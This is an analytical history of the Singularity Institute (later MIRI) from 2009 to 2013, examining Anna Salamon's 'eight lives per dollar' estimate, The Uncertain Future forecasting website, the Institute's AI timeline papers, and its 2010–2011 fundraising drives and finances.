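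The formula also doesn't allow for work that does harm. The LessWrong post gave a 20 percent chance that AI would turn out to be "conceptually clean", meaning that people could analyze its design mathematically. It considered a "messy" AI that had to learn by experiment three times as likely. The post warned that if the Institute studied only clean designs and discouraged work on messy ones, its success could leave people less prepared for a messy AI, so a gift might have "a small negative expected life cost". One commenter replied that most academic researchers already worked on messy AI, so more work on clean designs would probably do more good. Another answered that very few of those academics were trying to make messy AI safe.

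In the comments under the post, one reader dismissed an 80 percent chance of being killed by AI as "entirely devoid of content". Another had built a calculator with Salamon's numbers as the defaults and found that almost any research on threats to human survival gave huge returns. This result supports her claim that the bargain was robust, but it weakens the case for the Institute in particular, because a donor who accepted the method could have used it to justify a gift to somebody working on engineered viruses.

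### An average, not the value of the next dollar

Salamon divided the total benefit of the work by its total cost, which gives an average rather than the marginal value a donor needs. A commenter on *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety*, a later Effective Altruism Forum post, objects to the same step in a similar estimate. The commenter argues that 500 researchers would have much more than half the chance of success of 1,000, so an additional researcher adds less than the average. This is likely if people work on the most promising ideas first.

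In 2009 the same reasoning might have helped the Institute. If the first half of the $61 million supplied five of the seven percentage points and the second half supplied two, early dollars would save about 11 lives each and late ones between four and five. Very little of that money had been spent by 2009, so the next dollar would have been an early one and would have saved more than eight lives.

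Conversely, the research may be useless until somebody completes a full theory, which would take the whole $61 million. A gift of $100 would then save nobody unless others supplied the rest. Salamon's average fits either case, so a donor can't use it to tell which one is true.

Another LessWrong post, *Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar*, did try to estimate the value of one more dollar. It considers funding graduate students who take safety seriously, at $100,000 per student per year. It assumes a 10 percent risk from AI and that 30 percent of researchers ignore safety but could be persuaded. It calculates that a dollar reduces the risk by three in a billion and reports this as a little over two lives.

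Three in a billion times 7 billion people is actually 21 lives. The author was "instantly suspicious of the model" because the answer was so large, yet the published figure was ten times too small for the stated inputs. A tenfold error in an ordinary charity's cost of saving a life would probably look wrong at once, but here nobody had a sense of what the right answer should be.

### The warning and the later disputes

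Salamon warned, "Don't trust this calculation too much," because it contained many simplifications and estimated figures. She said that people should recalculate more carefully if the stakes looked high. This fits the talk's theme that a rough number is a reason to spend an afternoon working out a better one.

She then took back much of the caution, in effect telling listeners that the conclusion was reliable even though the details were not. She said she had discussed the estimate with a lot of people and that "the bargain seems robust". If AI improved gradually instead of in a sudden leap, she thought the answer might be about ten times lower, but this would still be an unprecedented amount of good for a little money or time. She ended by calling on people to fund AI research and the Institute. The New Atlantis called the numbers "especially silly" and the talk a "very underwhelming end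 to the summit".

The Institute doesn't seem to have used the figure in a written appeal. When it announced a matching drive in the summer of 2011, it promised donors only a "better than usual chance" to move its work forward. The figure came up instead in the LessWrong comments on that drive. Peter Wildeford, who was deciding where to give, called eight lives per dollar "an awful, awful lot" and wrote that he would give his money to the Institute if the claim was true. Another commenter thought that a rough calculation with such a result was probably wrong. Somebody else quoted Salamon's statement about the 800 lives and gave its timestamp in the recording, but left out her warning.

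In another LessWrong discussion, a user who partly remembered the figure guessed that it had come with many caveats and wide error bars. By then, Karnofsky was arguing generally against giving based on such estimates.

In September 2013 Alexander Kruel, a persistent critic of the Institute, included the claim in a list of numbers connected with the organization, by then called MIRI. His version, which he attributed to Salamon, was "8 lives saved per dollar donated to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute". She had said "per $100 of funding" and had not named the recipient in that sentence.

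Muehlhauser replied that Kruel had left out important context, above all the warning. He also pointed out that other charities had published estimates that proved too optimistic, including GiveWell's figure for VillageReach. But he also quoted Salamon's remark about robustness and said he definitely disagreed with it. Salamon agreed. The issue now seemed more complicated to her than it had in 2009, and her estimate of what a donation could do was "lower (though still high)". She would no longer call any particular calculation robust.

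Some users did not accept the defense. One called the estimate a travesty, made by multiplying invented numbers until they gave a self-serving result. Another answered the complaint about context by saying that the figure had been on a slide and was a main point of the talk. MIRI's defenders replied that Salamon had been estimating the value of a good outcome from AI, not the value of a gift to MIRI, which was pursuing only one route to that outcome.

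They were right about the arithmetic, since the implied cost is far too large for one small charity. Kruel's wording was inaccurate, and he should have included the warning. But Salamon worked for the Institute and asked the audience to fund it minutes after giving the number, so many of them would have understood it as Kruel did. One user asked whether the estimate was MIRI's official position, since MIRI had never retracted it. The answer was that MIRI had no official positions on research questions, only the opinions of individual people at a given time.

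## From dates to probability ranges in the Institute's forecasts, 2009 to 2013

In 2000 the Institute guessed that its AI would surpass humans around 2008 or 2010. Between 2009 and 2013 it had no official forecast for AI, but its staff wrote several papers on the subject and built a website where visitors could work out their own. This later work replaced dates with probabilities, usually in ranges so wide that very little could contradict them.

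### The Uncertain Future

The website was called The Uncertain Future. Seven people, including Salamon and her colleague Steve Rayhawk, did most of the work in the summer of 2008, according to the Singularity Institute's *Uncertain Future*, a note published with the code. The Institute announced the site's release on 12 December 2009.

The site's developers asked visitors when human-level AI would arrive. The Uncertain Future's *Frequently Asked Questions* defines this as AI that could make plans, solve problems and pursue complex goals about as competently as a person. It would not have to be conscious or match people at everything. The site's front page, *Visualizing "The Future According to You"*, divides the question into four parts: whether such AI is possible in principle, how long it would take if nothing unusual happened, whether a catastrophe might interrupt the research, and whether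 boosting human intelligence might speed it up.

Visitors gave most of their answers by choosing a best guess and a degree of uncertainty, from which the site drew a lognormal distribution, a lopsided hump with a long tail toward later dates. On such a curve, an event is as likely to take less than half the best-guess time as it is to take more than double that time. The site counted the years from 1950, roughly when serious AI research began, and its model stopped in 2070.

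It considered two routes to AI. One was to copy a human brain in software, which might work even if the programmers did not fully understand the result. *A5 Math*, one of the site's help pages, gives the chance that such a copy exists by a given year:

P(brain copy) = P(AI is possible) × P(enough hardware) × P(enough neuroscience)

Visitors estimated how long Moore's law would last, how much computing power a brain copy would need and how much money the best-funded project would have. The site used these estimates to calculate the hardware probability, which was the chance in each year that the project could afford a big enough computer.

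The other route was to design AI from a theory of intelligence, and here the visitor simply drew a curve for its arrival. The Uncertain Future's *A6 Math* combines the two:

P(AI) = P(brain copy) + P(designed AI) − P(brain copy) × P(designed AI)

The subtraction avoids counting twice the cases in which both kinds exist.

Smarter scientists could then bring the date forward. In an example from *A9 Math*, enhanced researchers produce ten extra years' worth of progress by 2050, so AI arrives that year instead of in 2060. Finally, the site estimated the chance of a nuclear war or other disaster, as *A8 Math* explains, and combined it with the chance of AI, using the same formula it had used to combine the two kinds of AI. The last curve, which *A10 Math* describes, therefore showed the chance that either AI or a disaster had ended business as usual by each year. A visitor who read it as a forecast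 of AI alone would have thought AI was closer than her own answers implied.

### A worked example

Suppose a visitor is 90 percent sure that AI is possible in principle and expects no help from enhanced scientists. The table shows her other answers for each of three years. The rows marked "calculated" show the results of the site's formulas.

| Has happened by | 2025 | 2040 | 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|
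| Enough hardware | 40% | 80% | 95% |
| Enough neuroscience | 10% | 50% | 80% |
| Brain copy (calculated) | 4% | 36% | 68% |
| Designed AI | 10% | 25% | 50% |
| Either kind of AI (calculated) | 13% | 52% | 84% |
| Disaster | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| AI or disaster (calculated) | 18% | 57% | 87% |

For 2040, the chance of a brain copy is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36. The chance of a brain copy or designed AI is 0.36 + 0.25 − 0.09 = 0.52, and including disaster raises it to 0.52 + 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.57.

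She considers each route unlikely to succeed by 2040, yet her answers together imply that AI is slightly more likely than not by then. The best argument for the method is that people who picture one route at a time can easily forget that several unlikely routes may add up to a likely result.

The formulas treat the answers as independent, which the developers admitted they aren't. If a rough copy of the brain were good enough, for example, it would need both less hardware and less neuroscience. In the extreme case, where the hardware is always ready whenever the neuroscience is, the chance of having both in 2040 rises from 40 to 50 percent, and the chance of a brain copy rises from 36 to 45 percent. The developers also warned that if all technologies advanced quickly or slowly together, both very early AI and long stagnation would be more likely than the site showed.

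The formulas also seem to contain a mistake. The first question covers AI of every kind, but the answer affects only the brain-copy route. Someone who was certain that AI was impossible but left a curve for designed AI in place would still have received that whole curve as a forecast.

Visitors with no opinion could press a button to load an expert's. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", had said in 2002 that human-level AI might take five years or 500, though he doubted it would take 500. The site turned this into a curve centered on about 2150, which gave AI roughly a 14 percent chance of arriving by 2070 and well under a 1 percent chance of arriving within McCarthy's five years. For the philosopher John Searle, the site loaded a 5 percent chance that AI is possible at all. But Searle had argued that running a program is not enough for real thinking, and a program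 that solved problems as well as people do would have met the site's definition whether or not it really thought.

The developers released the code in early 2011 and promised "rigorous, scientific forecasts of transhumanist technologies" in their announcement, reposted as *The Uncertain Future Forecasting Project Goes Open-Source* (2011). The arithmetic was rigorous enough, but the inputs were opinions, as the developers acknowledged elsewhere on the site. They compared probabilities to betting odds there and told visitors to widen their curves because people tend to be overconfident.

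### Stories and probabilities

Rayhawk, Salamon and colleagues (2009) presented the reasoning behind the site in *Changing the Frame of AI Futurism*, at a philosophy conference near Barcelona that July. They complained that the best-known futurists each focused on a single scenario. Psychologists had found that even experts put too much confidence in specific futures they can easily picture, and confident forecasts about AI contradicted one another. Extending a trend was no safer, since the conditions behind it might change. As a result, they wrote, policymakers usually neglected the broad category of "everything else".

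Their remedy was to divide a forecast into parts and give each part a probability distribution. They noted that Kurzweil had published ranges for his predictions without saying how likely those ranges were. Two people who disagreed about AI could also use the parts to find the source of their disagreement, such as how long Moore's law would last. Many users found that they had given less than half of their total probability to the future they considered most likely.

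The probability ranges were a clear improvement on the Institute's early forecasts, which gave likely years but no probabilities for other decades.

The paper attributed to "a number of analysts" the view that there was a "substantial chance" of human-level AI this century, and did not give the staff's own forecast. The questionnaire's developers had presumably filled it in themselves, and publishing their curves would have been the easiest way to tell donors what they believed.

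*Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the Institute's 2010 summary of its case by Yudkowsky, Salamon and several others, was equally reticent. What appears to be an early web version states, "We do not forecast any particular time when such AI will be developed." The Institute was not highly confident that AI would arrive within "the next several decades", because nobody had a clear picture of how to build it. But it did not rule this out, because researchers had better algorithms, much larger datasets, faster hardware and some help from neuroscience, none of which the optimists of the 1950s had. It concluded that its plans should allow for "medium-term" AI, a term it did not define.

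The web text of *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* discusses an intelligence explosion "should such an event eventually occur". A revised version says the Institute "doesn't know exactly when the intelligence explosion will occur", which is slightly bolder because it assumes that one will. The paragraph on timing hardly changed, so an editor was probably trying to write plainer English rather than state a new belief.

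### *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*

The most formal statement of these years took almost two years to write. The abstract of *The Intelligence Explosion* (Salamon and Bostrom 2011), published in January 2011, began, "In this century, broadly human-level artificial intelligence may be created." Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, directed the Future of Humanity Institute. Muehlhauser later became Salamon's co-author, and in December he posted part of a new draft on LessWrong under the username lukeprog.

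*Intelligence Explosion analysis draft #2* (2011) opened with nearly the same claim, and a reader objected, "This sentence says so little." The objection was fair, since "may" fits any probability above zero. The reader suggested writing that many experts believed AI might come as early as this century. That wording would have told people more about expert opinion but been no easier to disprove.

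The finished chapter came out in 2012 and did include numbers. Muehlhauser and Salamon argued that it would be a mistake to be 90 percent confident either that AI would arrive within the coming century or that it would not, which put a reasonable estimate between 10 and 90 percent. They listed factors that might slow AI down, such as the end of Moore's law or a collapse of society, and others that might speed it up, such as better algorithms and competition to be first. They called the chance of AI this century significant, and acknowledged that this was a judgment rather than a scientific result.

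The range excludes very little, but it does rule out Voss's near certainty, presented at an Institute event in 2007, that AI would arrive by 2017. It also rules out the flat dismissals of many skeptics.

### Armstrong and Sotala's study of past predictions

The Institute also looked at how other people's forecasts had turned out. Two of its researchers, Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter, searched the literature and built a database of AI predictions. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analyzed 95 entries that gave some kind of timeline, reducing each to a single "median AI" date to compare them.

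They tested two popular jokes about AI forecasts. The first is that forecasters always expect AI just before their own deaths, in time to benefit from it. The data did not support this. The second is that AI is always 15 to 25 years away. Here they did find a pattern, with over a third of the predictions falling in that window. Yudkowsky's 1999 estimate of 2020 would have fit, as would the 2029 date Kurzweil gave at the first Summit.

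Forecasts of that kind are convenient for the people who make them, because a date 20 years off is near enough to interest an audience and far enough away that few listeners will remember to check it. The pattern does not show that any particular forecast is wrong, since one made 20 years before AI arrives would be correct. But if people gave the same answer in 1965 and 2005, they were probably not basing it on how much work remained. AI Impacts draws a similar but weaker conclusion. It found that early and late predictions, apart from the very oldest, have similar distributions, which suggests that new evidence did not affect them much.

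Armstrong and Sotala's most damaging result was that experts' predictions looked the same as those of non-experts and as predictions that had already failed. This seemed to show that AI researchers had no special knowledge of when AI would arrive. It was also convenient for the Institute, because critics could no longer dismiss its staff's guesses as those of outsiders.

The comparison of experts with non-experts rested on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced it to the way Armstrong and Sotala had built and read their spreadsheet, and they agreed with her. The main clue, which she also explained in AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, was that the public dataset did not divide people into experts and non-experts. The correction removes the evidence that experts forecast no better than anyone else, though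 it doesn't show that they forecast well.

The dataset also counts a 1970s survey of computer scientists by the British AI researcher Donald Michie as one prediction, although he asked about ten times as many people as the handful known to have made public forecasts before 1980. Most of his respondents apparently thought that human-level AI would not arrive by 2014, so people who publish forecasts may be more optimistic than their colleagues. If so, the 15-to-25-year pattern describes public forecasts better than it describes expert opinion. Reducing each forecast to one date also discarded the uncertainty that Rayhawk and Salamon had wanted forecasters to state.

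### *When Will AI Be Created?*

In May 2013, a few months after the Institute became MIRI, Muehlhauser wrote in a blog post called *When Will AI Be Created?* that nobody could be confident that AI would come in the next 30 years, or that it would take more than 100. By "confident" he meant 70 percent sure. A reasonable person should thus have given AI less than a 70 percent chance of arriving by 2043 and more than a 30 percent chance of arriving by 2113.

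These limits allow very different beliefs. Someone who gave AI a 5 percent chance by 2043 and a 35 percent chance by 2113 would have satisfied both, and so would someone who gave it a 65 percent chance by 2043. The first person would have good reason to leave most of the preparation to the next generation, while the second would expect to need it within a working lifetime.

Muehlhauser's range was in line with outside opinion. In 2011 the Future of Humanity Institute surveyed people at a conference on the impacts of AI, and their median date for a 50 percent chance of human-level AI was 2050, according to AI Impacts. A 2005 survey of 26 technology experts had produced a median of 2085 for an AI able to do what a human brain does. People who attend such a conference are more likely than most to expect human-level AI, so overall opinion in 2011 may have been closer to 2085.

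### Whether beliefs moved

Yudkowsky's published position had clearly changed since 2000, because he now refused to forecast any date in a summary that carried his name. But most of this change came before 2009. He had already disowned his early dates, and by 2007 he was speaking of "the next few decades".

From 2009 onward the staff's published views barely changed. Salamon told the Summit audience in October 2009 that "we don't know the year", wrote in January 2011 that AI might arrive this century, and in 2012 rejected 90 percent confidence either way. All three statements could express the same belief, each a little more precisely than the last. Her estimate at the 2009 Summit that people had an 80 percent chance of eventually building AI is also consistent with that belief, since it covered later centuries. Vassar, the Institute's president for most of this period, was not an author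 of any of these papers, so they don't show what he believed.

After 2009, therefore, the Institute mainly changed how it expressed its forecasts. But its ranges were so wide that someone whose best guess moved from 2030 to 2080 between 2010 and 2013 could consistently have agreed with all of these statements. A donor could not have told from the Institute's papers whether it had become more or less worried about the near future. A single probability for 2030, updated each year, would have been enough to show this.

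### From uncertainty to early action

The Institute's papers used uncertainty as a reason to start work. The 2010 summary puts this in one sentence: given the stakes and the uncertainty about dates, it seems best to allow for AI in the medium term. As an argument for giving money, this needs five premises:

1. Nobody can rule out AI within a few decades.
2. AI that arrives before people know how to make it safe could be catastrophic.
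3. The safety research will take a long time, and later researchers can't fully make up for a late start.
4. Some of that research can be done usefully before anyone knows how to build AI.
5. An extra donation would pay for research of this useful kind.

The first premise is stronger than it may look. Suppose someone's best guess for AI is 2060, and she uses one of The Uncertain Future's curves. If she is very sure of herself and picks a narrow curve (a standard deviation of 0.05 in the base-10 logarithm of the years since 1950), the chance of AI by 2030 is about 0.3 percent. If she is much less sure and widens the standard deviation to 0.2, the chance rises to about 24 percent, even with the same best guess. The chance that AI arrives after 2100 also rises, to about 25 percent, but that doesn't remove the reason to prepare for 2030.

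A donor can also plan for early AI without thinking it likely. The Uncertain Future's developers told visitors not to adjust their estimates to be safe, because erring on the side of caution "always refers to actions, not beliefs". If a choice matters more in one scenario, people should give that scenario more weight in the decision, without raising their estimate of its probability. Suppose early AI has a 10 percent chance, and a gift does 20 times as much good if AI comes early as otherwise. The early case then accounts for about 69 percent of the gift's expected value (2 ÷ 2.9). A fundraiser could honestly have said that AI was probably far off and still have asked for money now.

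The argument depends mostly on premises three and four, and the main objection is that they are as uncertain as the date. The Institute could not predict when AI would arrive because nobody knew how to build it. For the same reason, nobody could know in 2010 whether a theory of safe AI would apply to the machines that people eventually built. To be consistent, a donor who widens her estimate of the arrival date should also widen her estimate of how useful early research will be, and that estimate may include a large chance that the research is useless.

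The Institute partly accepted this point in the summary. It expected ways of reducing the risk to become easier to find as advanced AI approached, so it recommended work whose benefits would compound over time. Some of its suggestions, such as better forecasting methods, models of an arms race between AI developers and a larger community of researchers, could help with many kinds of AI. Proofs about how a self-modifying program can keep its goals would help much less if the first powerful AI did not rewrite itself in the way the proofs assumed. The objection therefore applies most strongly to work on these proofs, which the Institute considered its primary approach.

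A donor could also have invested the money and given it later, when people knew more. At 5 percent a year, $1,000 grows to about $2,650 in 20 years. If there is a 20 percent chance that AI arrives first and makes the savings useless, their expected value is about $2,120. Waiting is then better unless a dollar given now does more than about 2.1 times as much good as a dollar given in 20 years. A dollar given now might do that much good if the first researchers would attract many others, as the Institute hoped, but it might do much less if they were working on the wrong kind of AI.

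Some people found these forecasts too uncertain to act on. Muehlhauser and Salamon replied in their 2012 chapter that uncertainty doesn't excuse anyone from making a prediction, because a decision not to fund safety research also implies one. This is true, but the implied prediction needn't be about dates. Someone who expected AI by 2030 could still have declined to give if they thought the research wouldn't help.

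In that case the donor has to guess how likely the research is to help, with no track record to go by. The Uncertain Future's developers had considered someone who assigns a probability of 5 percent when the true figure is one in a million. "You'll probably be OK," they wrote, because a person who says 5 percent already expects to be disappointed 19 times out of 20. For a donor, that error would make a gift look 50,000 times as valuable as it was. The reassurance holds only if about one in 20 such guesses comes true, and in 2010 nobody could check that for research on the safety of machines that did not yet exist.

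## The donation drives of 2010 and 2011

The Institute ran four large donation drives while its researchers were writing papers on how little anyone could know about when AI would arrive. All four drives met their targets, raising about $493,000 from the public and another $350,000 from matching donors. None of the four appeals included a forecast by the Institute of when AI would arrive.

| Drive | Closed | Given by the public | Matching money | Words about time | Reason to give at once |
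|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research Challenge | 28 Feb 2010 | $100,000 | $100,000 | "as long as it takes" | End of the match |
| Tallinn–Evans Challenge | 20 Jan 2011 | $125,000 | $125,000 | "This century" (Tallinn) | End of the match |
| Summer Challenge | 29 Aug 2011 | $125,000 | $125,000 | "steady progress" | End of the match |
| End-of-year fundraiser | 20 Feb 2012 | $143,049 | None announced | "more relevant than ever" | End of the tax year |

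### A price list for research

The Research Challenge opened on 23 December 2009. In MIRI's *Announcing the 2010 Singularity Research Challenge* (2009), the Institute promised "unusually good philanthropic returns", meaning better odds of a positive Singularity and lower odds of human extinction. Five sponsors put up the matching money, including Jason Joachim, who had pledged $2,000 for the small drive of 2004.

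The Institute wrote that it had been asking questions about the future for almost a decade and would continue "for as long as it takes". This suits a charity that does not know when AI will come, but the appeal's only urgency came from the matching deadline.

The Institute gave donors an unusual amount of detail about the work. Donors could pick a grant proposal, and once gifts had covered its full cost, the Institute publicly committed to the project. It warned that many projects would not go ahead without such gifts. A donor's blog post, *SIAI Matching Challenge* (2009), copied the budget for one paper. The Institute's standard estimate for a conference paper was 1.25 months of one person's work. It multiplied this by 1.5 because the subject drew on many fields, and priced a skilled researcher at $2,400 a month, which came to $4,560. Conference fees, flights and a motel added $1,400, for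 a total of $5,960.

Few donors used the list. More than $78,000 of the $100,000 went into the general fund, and only two papers received their full cost. One supporter gave €35 toward a paper on collective action problems, which a group can solve only if enough members do their share, but the paper fell short of its budget. Another user pointed out that everyone would benefit if somebody funded the paper, but each donor had an incentive to leave it to the others.

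MIRI's *2010 Singularity Research Challenge Fulfilled!* (2010) announced that the drive had reached its goal on the last day. The papers took much longer. One of the Institute's researchers later admitted that it had badly underestimated how hard it would be to get skilled people to write them, and that its planned progress reports had also failed. A paper on the coherence of human goals reached a conference in 2010. Another, on containing a superintelligence, was accepted at a conference that the organizers then canceled. An outside author agreed to write a paper on AI risk as a philanthropic cause but never delivered it.

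The strongest claim about urgency came up in a LessWrong discussion of the drive. A student asked whether the Institute would borrow money at student-loan rates, because if it wouldn't, he planned to pay off his loans before donating. Another user asked Vassar and reported that the Institute's discount rate was higher than student-loan rates "by any estimate", so people who could give now should.

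A discount rate measures how fast money loses value with delay. At 6 percent a year, $100 today is worth the same as $179 in ten years, so Vassar would have preferred $100 in 2010 to $179 in 2020. He need not have thought AI was close, because early money might also attract later donors. But the rate was a specific claim about how much value would be lost by waiting, and the Institute made no similar claim in its appeals.

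### "Only one shot"

In the Tallinn–Evans appeal of December 2010, the Institute wrote that smarter-than-human AI had "the potential" to set off an intelligence explosion, but did not say when. The phrase "this century" came from Tallinn, so the Institute did not have to defend that timeline.

He also said that humanity had "only one shot at getting the transition right", because the machines would steer history afterward. If so, people would have to do the safety work beforehand, since they couldn't learn from a failed first attempt. That is a good reason to prepare, whether the transition comes in 2020 or 2099. He concluded that the importance of the Institute's work "cannot be overestimated", but that follows only if the work makes that one attempt more likely to succeed.

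To show what donations could do, MIRI listed mostly past achievements: a program for visiting researchers, an increase from three resident researchers to four, the first draft of a book on rationality, over a dozen talks and a Summit with more than 600 attendees. The list did not show what another $250,000 would add. After the drive succeeded, MIRI's *Tallinn-Evans Challenge Grant Success!* (2011) described the use of the money only as operations in 2011, and added that money is "the unit of caring".

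Many donors announced their gifts in *Tallinn-Evans $125,000 Singularity Challenge*, the LessWrong thread about the appeal. One wrote a check for $13,200. A "poor college student" gave $100, another donor put off buying a laptop to donate, and a reader in India gave $500, or more than 23,000 rupees, which he said "really pinches". Others joked that the Institute had found a way to sell karma, the forum's points for popular comments, and one calculated a price of $32 per point.

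When the drive had raised $8,500, a donor added up the gifts announced in the thread and got about $6,700. So nearly four-fifths of the early money apparently came from people who already read LessWrong, which Yudkowsky had helped found and where he had written at length about AI. These readers already knew the subject, and the appeal's wording about dates may have made little difference to them.

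The deadline affected when people gave. One donor, who regretted making an annual gift a few days before the drive opened, gave the next year's donation early so that it would count toward the match.

### The bank balance

A user called Rain gave $2,700, "the current balance of my bank account", and later added $850. When another reader asked how anyone could safely do this, Rain cited a secure job with health insurance, a credit card with a high limit, a significant amount in stocks and bonds, and family who would help in an emergency. During the next drive Rain again donated the account's entire balance, $5,100, and mentioned having kept a Netflix subscription while giving away 26 percent of the previous year's gross income.

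Commenters then discussed a hypothetical John, who has a reliable job and an overdraft but none of Rain's other protections. One user calculated that John should give everything. He assumed a 97 percent chance that John would keep his job, in which case the gift was worth 27 units of good. In the other 3 percent of cases, John's hardship outweighed the gift and the result was minus 300. The average is 17.2 units (0.97 × 27 − 0.03 × 300), compared with about one unit for keeping the money.

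His opponents answered that eviction and ruined credit would be far worse than he assumed. They also said that John could build an emergency fund first and give the same amount a year later. This second objection holds even with the defender's own numbers. If John waits, he has a 97 percent chance of still having the money, and if the delay reduces the gift's value by a tenth, waiting is worth 23.6 units (0.97 × 24.3). Giving at once is better only if the delay reduces the gift's value by more than a third.

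The phrase "this century" does not suggest a loss that steep. A matching offer might cause one if it really doubled the gift and would never be repeated, but the Institute was running another match by July.

### Optimal philanthropy and its competitors

The Institute invited comparison with every other charity by addressing people interested in "optimal philanthropy". One user in the thread mentioned an argument, popular on LessWrong, that the only logical choices were to give the Institute nothing or one's whole charity budget, but he was not convinced. If charity A does two units of good per pound and charity B does one, £100 does the most good when all of it goes to A. This holds as long as the gift is too small to change how much good the next pound does.

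The donor must also be able to tell which charity is best. Another user suggested that someone might reliably identify the three best charities but fall for clever marketing when choosing among them. That person could sensibly split the money.

A third piece of advice was to look among small organizations doing "very important, almost entirely neglected things" that they had trouble marketing. This described the Institute well, along with several related groups. In December 2010 Thiel had presented eight such groups to about 200 people in an auditorium at the Palace of Fine Arts, where the 2007 Summit took place. Each group had about five minutes to explain its work, which included projects to reverse aging and build independent cities at sea.

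Xconomy reported that Thiel admitted these goals might sound "really weird and really strange" but argued that anything done for the first time will look weird. That may be true, but many bad ideas look weird too, so donors still need another way to choose. Thiel's offer didn't give them one, because he matched gifts to all eight groups on the same terms. If every guest had given the Institute the maximum of $1,000, it would have received $200,000 from them and another $200,000 from Thiel's foundation.

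### Watson and the summer appeal

The third drive had 19 backers, including Luke Nosek, Brian Cartmell and "Clippy", a LessWrong user who posed as an AI that wanted only to make paperclips. This time the Institute cited recent progress in AI, calling 2011 "a huge year" for the field in its appeal, which was reposted on LessWrong as *The $125,000 Summer Singularity Challenge* (2011). Watson, an IBM computer, had beaten two champions of the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in February, and the Institute said this made it clear that AI was "making steady progress".

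Watson's victory alone can't show that progress is steady, and the Institute didn't say what the progress was toward. Suppose a donor thought AI had a 30 percent chance of arriving by 2040. How much the victory should change that estimate depends on how much more likely such a victory was by 2011 if AI will arrive by 2040 than if it won't. If those chances were 80 percent and 60 percent, the estimate would rise to about 36 percent. If they were equal, it would stay at 30 percent.

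Readers of the appeal disagreed about this question. One thought Watson had little to do with general intelligence and compared it to a chess program. Another pointed to a final question asking for a US city whose airports were named for a war hero and a battle. A person can go through the big cities and their airports until "Midway" comes up, but Watson failed to answer Chicago, and this reader concluded that it could not invent a new method on the spot. Someone replied that people also follow a procedure when they invent methods, only a more complicated one. A more moderate reader considered Watson the best achievement in narrow AI (programs built for one kind of task) of "any given year".

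In its summary of 2010, the Institute had presented AI as a software problem that needed new insights. On that view, Watson was weak evidence about when AI would arrive, because it showed what a large company could do by combining many existing techniques. Watson was useful in a fundraising appeal mainly because it was widely known.

This thread also contained the most direct complaint about urgency. A reader who remembered the previous drive and expected more drives in future objected that phrases like "Now is your chance" created "an artificial sense of urgency", though he still donated. Another reader replied that only on LessWrong would people treat ordinary charity fundraising as a dark art. The first reader was right that the deadline was artificial, since the work would have been worth just as much on 1 September as on 31 August.

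Deadlines seemed to work. MIRI's *2011 Summer Matching Challenge Success!* (2011) announced that the drive had reached $125,000 near midnight on 29 August. In *2011 summer matching challenge success* (2011), a reader recalled a total below $30,000 about two weeks earlier. If that is right, three-quarters of the money arrived in about the last two weeks. The same reader wondered whether the surge had followed an announcement by Yudkowsky about the update schedule of his Harry Potter fan fiction, and another user later remembered faster chapters as part of a successful drive, but neither mentioned news about AI.

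The summer appeal ended with a statement from Thiel about marginal value. His key question was "Where can a small amount make a big difference?", and he called support for the Institute "a very leveraged kind of philanthropy". As the first outside investor in Facebook, Thiel could eventually judge that investment by the price of his stake, but with the Institute he could see only how little it spent. That "shoestring budget", as he called it, did not show that donations were highly leveraged, because the benefit could also be small.

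### Whether anyone else was working on it

The Institute made its strongest claim that others were neglecting the problem during an appeal on Philanthroper, a website that featured one charity a day and asked visitors for a dollar. On the Institute's day, its staff urged LessWrong readers to contribute and told them, "No one else is seriously focused on this problem." Yet in late 2009 Salamon had told a prospective donor that the Future of Humanity Institute was also effectively reducing such risks and could use more money.

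Philanthroper's founder promoted the appeal in Gizmodo's *Give $1 to Stop Terminators. Seriously*. He introduced the Institute by describing the doubling of transistors on a chip, although the Institute had argued that faster chips would not solve the problem of building AI. He was franker than the Institute's own fundraisers about the chance of success, writing that programming a godlike intelligence to think a certain way "may be impossible". He then told readers that anyone who didn't give would be the first sent to blow up Skynet, the hostile computer in the *Terminator* films.

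The money mattered little, since it would have taken about 2,700 of these donors to equal Rain's first gift. The publicity may have helped more, although it associated the Institute with killer robots. The Institute was actually worried about an AI indifferent to people, a concern the article mentioned only briefly.

By the end of 2011 the claim had become more modest. In the winter appeal, Louie wrote that the Institute had worked on making smarter-than-human AI safe "longer than anybody", which left open the possibility that others were working on it too. The appeal named recent books on machine ethics, robot ethics and military robots as signs that the world was "waking up", but said that this work covered only limited kinds of AI, a claim donors could check by looking at the books.

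The same books were the evidence given for calling AI "more relevant than ever". They show growing interest in the subject, not progress in the technology. If AI is coming at all, each year brings it a year closer, so the phrase would have been equally true in 1990. Both 2011 appeals also mentioned that the Singularity had been on the cover of TIME, but neither repeated the year printed on that cover, 2045, which was Kurzweil's date.

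The winter headline also put slight pressure on readers to give, with the words "only 20% filled so far". MIRI's *2011-2012 Winter Fundraiser Completed* (2012) gives 27 December as the first day, and readers were already commenting under the headline by that evening. If the date is right, the drive made a very fast start, raising a fifth of its goal in a day. Its 101 donors gave an average of about $1,400 each. Although their gifts were not matched, they gave more in total than the public had given to any of the three matched drives.

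### What the tax filings showed

Reinhart began his review of the Institute's finances in the spring of 2011, between the Tallinn–Evans and summer drives. He found that a few large donors supplied most of the income, rather than the broad base of small donors he had expected. Summit revenue had roughly kept pace with costs, and the conference made a surplus in 2010, though he had expected it to lose money. Salamon had given a slightly less favorable account the year before, saying that the Summit made money only if one ignored the time Vassar spent on it.

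Most of the Institute's spending went on people. Staff told Karnofsky that Yudkowsky earned about $80,000 a year, Vassar $60,000, the chief operating officer $50,000 and Salamon $36,000. The program for visiting researchers cost another $15,000 a month, including room and board. Together these come to about $406,000 of the roughly $500,000 the Institute needed each year.

Yudkowsky's pay caused a brief scandal after Reinhart counted one sum twice in an early draft of the review, *SIAI Fundraising* (2011), which made it look as if Yudkowsky had received about $180,000 in 2009. One reader called this the worst thing he had ever learned about the Institute. Another calculated that donating a dollar was like raising a $180,000 salary by 28 cents. Yudkowsky corrected the figure to $95,550, the amount in the filing, but he thought even that was too high because the payroll company had counted his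 January 2010 pay in 2009.

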